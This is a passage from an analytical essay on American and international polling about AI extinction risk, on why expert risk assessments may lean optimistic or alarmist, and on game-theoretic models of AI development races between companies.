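Pollsters who ask about likelihood get an even wider range of answers. In October 2025 Yahoo and YouGov found that most Americans thought AI would probably destroy humanity one day (discussed in Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things*). Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a much lower figure from a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the American magazine The Argument.

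Two more polls followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll of 2,064 adults commissioned by the news organisation Politico. ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos polled 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

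| Poll | What people judged | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | whether AI will destroy humanity | somewhat or very likely | 53% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | whether humanity will go extinct because of AI | likely | 27% |
| Politico, September 2026 | the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | moderate, significant or almost certain | 63% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | high | 33% |

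The Politico and ABC results are closer than they look. Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* gives Politico's full results: 17% called the destruction of humanity almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk, 26% a moderate one, 15% a very small one and 7% none, while 15% gave no answer. The two highest categories total 37%, not far from the 33% who told ABC's pollsters that the risk was high. Either poll could support a report that about a third of Americans see a serious danger. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, also counted the people who called the risk moderate, but calling a risk moderate does not necessarily mean being terrified of it.

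Politico's scale also had no option between "moderate" and "very small". A person who put the risk at 5% would have had to choose one of them, and many would probably have picked "moderate", which was nearer the middle of the scale. The word "could" also makes the answers harder to interpret, because someone who is almost certain that AI could destroy humanity may be describing how powerful it is rather than predicting what it will do.

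The Yahoo figure is about twice The Argument's, which is harder to explain. "Destroy humanity" is vaguer than "go extinct", so some people who chose it may have been thinking of social collapse. Registered voters are also older on average than adults in general, and older people worry less about AI. Neither difference seems big enough to explain the gap by itself.

Fewer people say AI is likely to cause human extinction when the question sets a deadline. In April 2023, 44% of Americans told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to end the human race, with no date given. Later that month Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked 2,444 adults about fixed periods. It estimated that 9% of the public thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. Its scale also included "slightly likely", which gave doubtful people an option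 below "moderately likely".

In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people for the percentage chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15% and the mean was 26%, but the most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of people answered exactly zero.

Those percentages should be treated with caution. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the public, the median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 from all causes was only 5%, and a tiny fraction of that when people answered in odds. The risk from AI alone cannot be three times the total risk. The two samples differed, but the more likely explanation is that most people have no settled number in mind and make one up when asked.

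### What a change of wording does

YouGov tested some of these effects. Its first poll in April 2023 had asked about a pause in AI research, mentioning "profound risks to society and humanity", just before asking about the end of the human race. Critics said this would have primed people to worry. YouGov then ran a second poll of 1,000 people that removed the warning, listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction and let people say that AI could not possibly cause it. As in the first poll, 46% were concerned, so the question order had not produced the result.

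But "somewhat concerned" can mean little, since a quarter of Americans in the second poll were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race. Before the poll named any causes, 43% were concerned about human extinction in general, but 66% were then concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons. Naming a cause made people more worried, just as AI researchers gave a higher risk when AI Impacts mentioned loss of control. AI ranked fifth of the nine causes, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change.

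Rethink Priorities objected that "concerned" is ambiguous, since it could mean that a person thinks the outcome is probable, thinks it would be terrible, or feels anxious about it. The same objection applies to the highest figure of 2026. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", though only 38% were very concerned. A person can be concerned about that possibility while thinking extinction very unlikely.

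The way pollsters describe AI may also affect the answers they get. In early 2023, Monmouth described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. In a Rethink Priorities poll a few months later, 48% did. Monmouth's description may have made people think of hostile robots, but the two polls also offered different answer choices, and Rethink Priorities was not sure what caused the difference.

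Pollsters also recruit their samples differently. ABC's pollsters used a panel that Ipsos recruits at random, whereas people sign up for YouGov's panel themselves. Weighting corrects for age, education and past votes, but it can't fully correct for whatever makes someone join a panel, or for people who click through the questions carelessly. Careless answers most distort estimates of rare opinions, such as being certain that AI will kill everyone.

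### Party, age and experience

In 2023, fear of AI differed little by party. When Rethink Priorities asked for the most likely cause of extinction, 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats chose AI. By October 2026, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported an even wider gap on AI's risks in general, which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called very serious.

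The partisan split may come from people taking cues from politicians. President Trump has called the warnings a hoax, while Democrats in Congress have demanded tighter control. This explanation fits the timing only roughly, because in early 2026, before the public warnings of that September, Democrats were already more worried than Republicans about technology ending humanity. Values may also contribute, as they did in Dan Kahan's experiment on nanotechnology. The split is smaller than on many issues. In Politico's poll, 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris voters.

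Views have differed by age for longer. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 and 30% of those over 65 were concerned about AI ending humanity. Young people were also more worried about asteroids and alien invasions, by just as wide a margin, so much of this difference has little to do with AI.

Surveys conflict on whether people who use AI worry about it more. In 2023, 63% of frequent users were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used AI. But heavy users worried less about AI in Chapman University's annual survey of American fears in spring 2026, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). The two surveys measured different fears, and people who had taken up AI tools by April 2023 were probably younger and more interested in the technology than those using them three years later.

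### Opinions on slowing down

Americans agree more about the speed of AI development than about the risk of extinction. In a poll conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026 by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said it was too fast, and people under 30 were more worried than those over 60. About eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

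Other polls that month had broadly similar results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% chose slowing down and 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. In Politico's poll, which offered a starker choice, 48% wanted a pause because AI was already "good enough", and 31% wanted development to continue for its benefits.

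Many people wanted to slow AI development before the alarm of 2026. In April 2023, YouGov asked three randomly chosen groups different versions of a question about a six-month pause. Support was 57% when the question gave no arguments, 61% when it mentioned the technology leaders who wanted a pause, and 60% when it added their critics' reply. When Rethink Priorities asked a more neutral version, support was 51%. Wording therefore affects public support for a pause much less than it affects estimates of extinction. But nobody told the respondents what they might lose from a pause.

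### Belief without priority

The Argument's pollsters also asked voters to name their two most important issues. Only 6% named AI, and 25% of all voters thought extinction from AI likely but did not name it. Only about 2% both thought extinction likely and named AI, so most of those who named it must have had some other reason, such as jobs.

Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of Americans in April 2023, and 68% in June, worried only a little or not at all in daily life about AI's harmful effects. When people had to choose the single most likely cause of human extinction, 42% picked nuclear war and 4% picked AI, fewer than picked asteroids or pandemics. Most people did not dwell on extinction by AI, even though it would be sudden, involuntary and unfamiliar, much like the hazards that people dreaded in psychologists' studies.

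Part of the explanation is that the list has room for only two issues. A voter struggling with rent and medical bills may care a good deal about AI and still put it third. Many people also expect the danger to come late, if at all, while elections concern the next few years. The share who thought extinction at least moderately likely more than doubled when the period grew from ten years to fifty.

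Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger stays theoretical to voters until they see effects in their own lives. They point out that voters oppose banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI has already made the most difference. Once voters see such effects, opinion can move quickly. Jain compares AI with abortion, where polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022 did not show how badly the ruling would hurt Republicans.

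Many Americans also doubt that AI will become very capable. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 26% thought AI was already better than professionals at scientific research, and 28% thought it would be in ten years. For running a business, the figures were 12% and 14%. The usual argument for extinction assumes that AI will outperform people at nearly everything, and someone who expects so little progress has not absorbed it. They may have answered "likely" because of a film or a headline. Rethink Priorities worried that such questions elicit "pseudo-opinions", which people form on the spot and do not act on.

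Others may take the danger seriously but feel helpless. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the killer robots of *The Terminator*, but said he could do nothing to control where AI was going.

His order of concerns seems common. In the Chapman survey, fear of AI harming the political process ranked third and of AI hurting the economy seventh, the first time any fear of AI had reached the top ten. In October, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and 65% a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, about twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction. Quinnipiac found people more concerned about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%).

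Most people support action on AI risk, even though they give it low priority. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. A politician who proposes such rules can expect approval but, judging by The Argument's poll, few extra votes. That poll came before the break-in at Hugging Face and the warnings of September, so the 6% figure may have risen since. During the Cold War, too, public fear of the bomb led to action only in bursts.

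### The public and the experts

In 2025, the Pew Research Center compared the views of 5,410 American adults with those of 1,013 AI experts, whom it had found through AI conferences. 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. About half of the public (51%) felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts. The public was also more likely to expect AI to lead to fewer jobs (64%, compared with 39% of the experts).

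An expert can expect AI to benefit the country and still think it might cause human extinction, so these results do not show that experts dismiss that risk. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, researchers' median answer was a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. Rethink Priorities' median for the public was higher, at 15%, even though its question covered only extinction. But the public's figure is much less reliable, so it is uncertain how far apart the groups are on extinction. They clearly differ about AI's ordinary effects. The experts know more about what AI can do, but their careers depend on it, while members of the public may be thinking of jobs that AI could take from them.

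### An audience at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) tested whether people change their estimates of the risk after hearing the arguments. Nate Soares spoke at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same survey questions before and after the event.

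The researchers asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead "largely unimpeded". The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answers. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject changed the most, with nine raising their estimate and none lowering it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate, and none raised it.

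The audience was not representative of the public. They had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, and their median estimate beforehand was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates who were given the same statement in 2024. The assumption that nobody would restrain the companies probably raised the estimates, and the answer scale may have raised them too, because five of its seven ranges lay above 20%.

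The rise is also weaker evidence of persuasion than it looks. Soares was the speaker and co-wrote the study, there was no comparison group, and people who had just listened to him may have felt some pressure to agree, though their answers were anonymous. The experiment shows that an hour's discussion can change the views of interested newcomers, but not how long the effect lasted or what a talk by a sceptic would have done.

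### Differences between countries

Americans, like people in other Western countries, rank AI low among the likely causes of extinction. When YouGov asked people in several Western countries to pick up to three likely causes from a list, 9% to 16% in each country chose AI or robots, and 53% to 65% chose nuclear war. In the United States, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic (YouGov, 2025). People in English-speaking countries were more negative about AI in general than western Europeans were. Worry was growing in Britain by September 2026, as the title of YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* indicates.

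The contrast with China is much greater. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China thought products and services that use AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos cautions that its online sample in China is more urban and better educated than the population. Some Chinese respondents may also have hesitated to criticise a technology that their government promotes. And people whose incomes have risen along with new technology have good reason to expect that to continue.

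But the Ipsos question was about products, not human survival. A person can like an AI shopping assistant and still fear superhuman AI, as many Americans who use AI every week may do. The figures therefore suggest that Chinese leaders face less public pressure over AI's everyday effects than American leaders do, but they do not show that people in China think extinction is less likely than Americans do. American voters seem less preoccupied with beating China than their president is. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half thought it very important for the government to compete with China on AI, far fewer than wanted the government to keep AI under human control.

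## Why assessments have leaned towards optimism, and whether they have

Experts and officials have both understated and overstated technological risk, though many people who write about the subject believe they usually understate it. NASA's managers were far too optimistic about the Space Shuttle, but the physicists who asked whether a bomb could ignite the air exaggerated the danger on purpose, and the first forecasts of nuclear winter were too pessimistic. Famous cases can't show which error is more common, because people mostly remember the assessments that went badly wrong. Scholars have still proposed several causes that would generally make assessments more optimistic.

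### Who enters a field and who stays

People who think a technology is dangerous rarely train to build it, and some who come to think so later stop working on it, as Kate Adamala did with mirror cells and Jacob Coxon did with AI at Anthropic. Over time, the people who know a technology best would mostly be people who trust it, even if they all judged it honestly.

Some of the best evidence concerns nuclear power. *Politics and scientific expertise*, a 1993 study of 1,011 scientists and engineers, found that life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. This fits the idea that people see less risk in technologies their own field builds, since reactors are mostly the work of physicists and engineers. But the survey cannot show whether people chose a field because of their views or picked up the views at work. It also cannot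 show who was right, since physicists know more about reactors and life scientists know more about what radiation does to the body.

Selection can make a field more pessimistic as well as more optimistic, because people tend to build technologies they think are promising and study dangers they think are real. It may have made the experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament more pessimistic, since many of them had links to effective altruism.

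### Promises and funding

A new technology has to attract money before anyone can show that it works. Sociologists who study expectations argue that forecasts therefore help to create the future they describe. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) argues that expectations attract investment, give researchers a common goal and make their work look legitimate. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) points out that this matters most before a product reaches the market, because investors have to keep paying while its value is still unproven. Once a sponsor has funded a laboratory's promise, a researcher who raises doubts puts the money at risk.

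There is good evidence that promoters oversell benefits. Expectations Network's *About the network*, a page by scholars in this field, names stem cells and nanotechnology as fields that rely on visionary claims, and reports that early hype is often vastly out of proportion to results. But people who oversell a technology's benefits don't necessarily underestimate its dangers, because an inflated idea of what it can do may lead them to exaggerate both. Eric Drexler had enormous hopes for molecular assemblers and equally enormous fears, and when Richard Smalley argued that such machines were impossible, he dismissed both the promise and the threat. The theory can explain why people with funding to protect play down a danger, but not how much that motive distorts their estimates.

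### Financial interest

The best measurements of how funding affects research findings come from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If half of the other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about two-thirds of sponsored ones would. The sponsored studies were no worse on the usual measures of quality, so the bias must come from something those measures miss, such as which outcomes a company chooses to test or which results it publishes.

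How studies report harms is the most relevant comparison for risk assessment, but it has the weakest evidence. Only four papers covered it. They gave a ratio of 1.37, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.64 to 2.93.

The effect also varies between fields. *Source of Funding and Results of Studies of Health Effects* (Huss, Egger and colleagues, 2006) covers experiments that exposed people to the kind of radiation mobile phones emit. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* covers reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and body weight, and *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* covers trials of probiotics and similar additives in infant formula. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* covers animal tests of statins, which lower cholesterol.

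| Subject | Result counted | With industry funding | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones | at least one effect on the body | 4 of 12 | 9 of 11 |
| Sweetened drinks | favourable to sweeteners | 3 of 4 | 1 of 23 |
| Infant formula | positive conclusion | 32 of 40 | 7 of 11 |
| Statins in animals | conclusion favours the drug | 18 of 19 | 21 of 28 |

The difference for infant formula is small enough to be due to chance. In the statin studies, researchers without industry money measured larger benefits, even though they endorsed the drugs less often.

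The phone studies come closest to a risk assessment. The odds of finding an effect were 4 to 8 with industry money and 9 to 2 with public or charitable money, so the odds ratio is

(4/8) / (9/2) ≈ 0.11.

Industry-funded studies of phones reported effects less often than publicly funded ones, but this does not show that the industry's studies were wrong. The typical publicly funded study tested ten outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. If phones had no effect and the outcomes were independent, about 40% of such studies would still report at least one effect by chance, but 82% did. The typical industry study tested 17 or 18 outcomes, so about 59% would report an effect by chance, but only 33% did. Outcomes within a study are related, which lowers both expected figures. The industry's results may therefore be close to what chance would produce, while the rate in publicly funded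 studies looks high. Either phones do have some small effect, or researchers without industry money found effects too easily.

Huss and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell which kind of funding produced more accurate results. *Trends in the incidence of brain cancer* reports that a recent review found, with moderate certainty, that phones probably do not increase the risk of the main brain tumours. This does not show that the industry's studies were right, because the experiments Huss and colleagues compared measured outcomes such as brain waves and hormones rather than tumours. Kundi and Hutter (2026), in *Interpretation of Epidemiological Studies*, still argue that phones may make existing tumours grow faster.

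Money can also influence which questions researchers ask. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) gives the example of tobacco companies that promoted genuine research on asbestos and lung cancer, which drew attention away from cigarettes. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of the social media research in top journals had ties to industry, most of them undisclosed. It also found that research with such ties focused less on the effects of platform-wide features.

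The share of AI papers with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch, 2025). *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) objects that an article calling for more evidence before strict regulation did not disclose the business ties of five of its seventeen authors. Neither paper measures whether industry money leads AI researchers to report lower risks. In September 2026, employees of AI companies published some of the highest estimates of extinction risk, which a simple theory of financial interest would not predict.

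### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, argues in *The Certainty Trough* (1998) that trust in a technology does not simply increase with closeness to it. The people who build a system know its errors and the guesses behind its test results, so they have some doubts. People who use or manage it see only the finished product and doubt it least. Outsiders who distrust the whole enterprise doubt it most. On a graph of doubt against distance from the work, the line dips in the middle, which gives the trough its name.

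The Shuttle partly fits this pattern. NASA's managers were more confident than any of the engineers, but the most confident engineers were those at Rocketdyne, which built the main engines.

MacKenzie offered the curve as a rough sketch, and it is easy to fit to almost any case by choosing who counts as a user. It also treats the makers as one group, even though Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared a prize for developing the same kind of AI, disagree sharply about its dangers.

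### Personal optimism

In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked more than 200 American students to compare their chances of various events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought they were less likely than their classmates to have a heart attack or get divorced, and more likely to enjoy their work. They could not all be right, and Weinstein called the pattern unrealistic optimism. A scientist with the same tendency might underestimate the danger of their experiments.

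In 2011 Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn showed that the method can produce apparent optimism where none exists. Suppose a disease will strike 10% of students, and each of them somehow knows whether he or she will get it. On a scale from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely), 90% correctly answer −3 and 10% correctly answer +3. The average is

0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 3 = −2.4,

which looks like strong optimism, although nobody has made a mistake. The scale has no room for the unlucky 10% to show how far above average their risk is. Serious illnesses and accidents are mostly rare, so this problem affects many of the events that psychologists ask about. They still dispute how much of the bias is real.

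Even if the bias is real, it may not apply to extinction, which would kill everyone, so nobody could expect to be luckier than others. Judging by the polls, the public does not seem optimistic about AI. Paul Slovic argues in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that emotion and political values influence scientists' judgements of risk as well as the public's, especially when scientists are at the limits of their expertise. These influences could make an estimate too optimistic or too pessimistic.

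### The cost of raising an alarm

Scientists may look foolish if they predict a disaster that never comes, but if they keep quiet and one does come, they share the blame with everybody else. Public agencies have similar incentives. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, cite a 1987 argument that once an agency admits a hazard exists, it will have to do something about it. The public may ask why it did not act sooner, and the industry may accuse it of creating hysteria.

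Robert Oppenheimer's advice against the hydrogen bomb counted against him when he lost his security clearance, and the AI researchers of the 1990s avoided talk of superhuman machines partly because earlier claims had embarrassed their field. Nobody can count the people who had doubts and said nothing, but comparing public statements with answers to questionnaires is a partial check. In 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers wanted to reassure the public, yet the most-cited authors who answered a survey a few years later put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 8% on average. They were not the same people as the panel, so this is only a hint that researchers worried more in private.

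The career risk of speaking publicly about extinction also changes. In 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement about extinction with no obvious harm to their careers. When Coxon resigned in 2026, several researchers published their own estimates within days. He may have made it easier for them by speaking first.

### Who has to prove what

Scientists normally expect whoever claims an effect to prove it, and accept the claim only if chance would rarely produce the same data. This keeps many false discoveries out of journals, but when the effect is a hazard, it also means treating a product as safe until somebody proves otherwise. In 1978 the economist Talbot Page argued that regulators should compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that an activity is dangerous, *C* the cost of wrongly allowing it and *B* the cost of wrongly banning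 it. A ban is worthwhile if

*p* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *B*.

If *C* is 99 times *B*, a ban is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 1%. Officials who wait until they are 95% sure of the danger will allow many activities that this rule would ban.

Before the Challenger launch, engineers had to prove that flying was unsafe. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* blames resistance to precaution partly on scientists who wait for very strong evidence and on businesses that fear the cost. Hansen and Tickner add that assessors usually treat the risk from hazards they have not identified as zero.

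However, the burden of proof often falls on those who claim that a technology is safe. Drug companies have to show that a new medicine is safe before they can sell it, and American regulators deliberately build cautious assumptions into many estimates of cancer risk. When researchers asked scientists on both sides of the nuclear debate to choose radiation safety standards, both groups leaned towards caution. A National Academies review points out that cautious estimates do not always protect people, because the officials who set the standards may compensate for the caution and the precautions may create new risks.

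### Pressures towards alarm

Some people benefit from making a technology seem dangerous. Huss and colleagues left one study of phones out of their review because a company that made radiation shielding had paid for it. They also suggested that public agencies and charities might be more likely to fund researchers with an environmentalist agenda. Campaign groups can raise donations more easily for an urgent threat, and frightening forecasts attract more attention than reassuring ones.

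Political views may also influence these assessments. In *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, Rothman and Lichter (1987) argued that for some influential groups, worry about nuclear power was partly a substitute for wider criticism of American society, and that journalists' politics affected their coverage of it. Their evidence came largely from attitude surveys, which can show that fear of reactors goes with certain politics, but confidence in reactors does too. Dan Kahan found a similar pattern in his experiment on nanotechnology.

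Critics of the AI companies say that talk of extinction is advertising, because it makes the companies' products sound powerful. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, saying that people might misuse it, and some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full version that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In 2023 Andrew Ng accused large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction to bring in rules that would hurt their open-source competitors.

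Such motives are plausible, but they cannot explain most of the concern. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener had no AI product to sell, and neither did most of the conference authors whom AI Impacts surveyed. A company can also benefit from a true warning. The advertising theory is a good reason to give little weight to a chief executive's estimate, but it is not evidence about whether AI is safe.

The strongest reason to distrust alarming predictions is their track record. In 1960 the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said it was certain that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years if the arms race continued. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but far fewer did. Observer selection makes the record of extinction predictions look worse than it should, because no one would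 be left to record a correct one. But it does not explain Snow's and Ehrlich's failed predictions, since people would have survived both disasters.

### Counting missed warnings and false alarms

A count of past assessments that proved too optimistic or too pessimistic would be better evidence than any list of motives. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a report on hazards, such as asbestos, that officials had failed to control in time. It drew 12 lessons from 14 case studies, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. The agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is a second volume on the same theme.

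Every case in the first volume was a missed warning because the editors were looking for missed warnings. They invited industry representatives to suggest cases of unnecessary precaution but received no suitable examples. The report documents many times when officials ignored good evidence of danger, but its cases can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, collected 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk did not exist.

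| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Precaution would have created another risk | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were an American warning label on the sweetener saccharin, delays in approving irradiated food, extra planting against a maize disease in 1971, and the swine flu vaccination of 1976. Early that year, soldiers at an army base in New Jersey caught a flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate all Americans, saying, "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution." About 40 million people received the vaccine, but no epidemic followed. By mid-December, doctors had reported 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal, and the disease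 was more common among vaccinated people.

Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible on the evidence available. However, the committee never openly discussed one adviser's suggestion to make the vaccine and store it until the virus spread. Similarly, in 1950 nobody studied a ban on testing hydrogen bombs.

They conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but four false alarms in 88 cases do not establish this. Cox (2007) objected in *Regulatory False Positives* that their criteria allowed them to label many uncertain risks as real without showing any harm. The list puts monosodium glutamate, a common flavouring, among the real risks, which many food scientists would dispute. It also counts some subjects more than once, including three claims about second-hand smoke. If all 32 uncertain cases turned out harmless, and regulators had acted on every one, false alarms would rise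 from four to 36, or 41% of the list.

Most of the 88 cases came from a few books by critics of regulation, who presumably chose the examples that seemed most embarrassing, so they are not a random sample of regulations. Even so, at least 28 of them look like real risks. But the list can't show what share of all precautions were unnecessary, and it leaves out products that companies abandoned because they feared regulation.

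### Specialists, the public and the people who decide

Whether assessments lean towards optimism also depends on whose one counts. The public has seldom been the most optimistic group about technologies it dreads. Specialists have leaned both ways. Oppenheimer's committee opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, while the physicists who reviewed Brookhaven's collider at first overstated its margin of safety.

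Decision-makers often see only a summary of the specialists' work, and the summary may be more reassuring than the full report, as it was for the 1975 reactor study. But officials can also be too pessimistic. President Ford prepared for a pandemic that did not come, and American officials in the 1950s wrongly feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. In both cases, officials may have been trying to avoid the mistake they expected to be blamed for most.

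People can accept a risk without being optimistic about it. Truman went ahead with the hydrogen bomb because he feared that the Soviet Union would build one anyway, and nothing suggests that he thought the weapon was safe.

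## Competition between AI companies and between states, 2013 to December 2026

The most common objection to slowing down AI is now that a rival would build it anyway, which was also Truman's reason for building the hydrogen bomb. Companies make this argument about each other, and American politicians make it about China. It combines a claim about incentives, which researchers can examine with simple mathematical models, and a prediction about what particular rivals will do, which requires evidence about those rivals.

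### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum *μ*. It chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

*c* − *s*,

and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

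Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity between the teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own.

The simplest case is one where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. By cutting safety slightly, a team becomes a little more likely to win, but any victory is also a little more likely to end in disaster. With *n* teams, these effects balance when

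*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

and every team chooses complete safety if that comes to more than 1. A larger *μ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners, which makes everyone safer. More teams and more hostility both reduce safety. A team with many rivals will probably lose whatever it does, so it has less reason to worry about what would follow if it won.

With *μ* set at 2, the model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

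| Teams and hostility | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information raises the danger because teams can use it to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader can see how close the second team is, and it cuts precautions until that team would no longer gain by trying to overtake it. The leader's level of safety is then its lead divided by *e*, the enmity between the teams, so the danger is greatest when the lead is narrow and enmity is high.

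There are exceptions. When skill matters little and hostility is low, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Adding teams can also reduce the danger when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because a larger field is more likely to include a team strong enough to win without taking risks.

In the model, the first team to finish takes the whole prize, everyone knows how dangerous it is to cut corners, and nobody can enforce an agreement. The percentages describe that hypothetical race and are not forecasts.

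### When rushing pays

Real companies disagree about the danger, and a smaller example shows why that matters. In it, two firms each choose to be careful or fast. Winning is worth 100 unless a catastrophe follows, and each firm loses *D* if there is a catastrophe, whichever firm caused it. A careful winner causes a catastrophe 2% of the time and a fast winner 10%. If only one firm is fast, it wins 90% of the time. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time.

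A firm that rushes against a careful rival wins safely with probability 0.9 × 0.9, which is worth 81. The chance of a catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.02, or 9.2%. The same arithmetic gives the firm's average result in each case:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 49 − 0.02*D* | 9.8 − 0.092*D* |
| Firm is fast | 81 − 0.092*D* | 45 − 0.1*D* |

Against a careful rival, rushing gains 32 and adds 7.2 percentage points of risk, so it is worthwhile if *D* is below 32 / 0.072, or about 440. Against a fast rival, rushing gains 35.2 but adds only 0.8 percentage points of risk, because the rival would probably have won and run the risk anyway. Rushing is then worthwhile if *D* is below 35.2 / 0.008, or 4,400.

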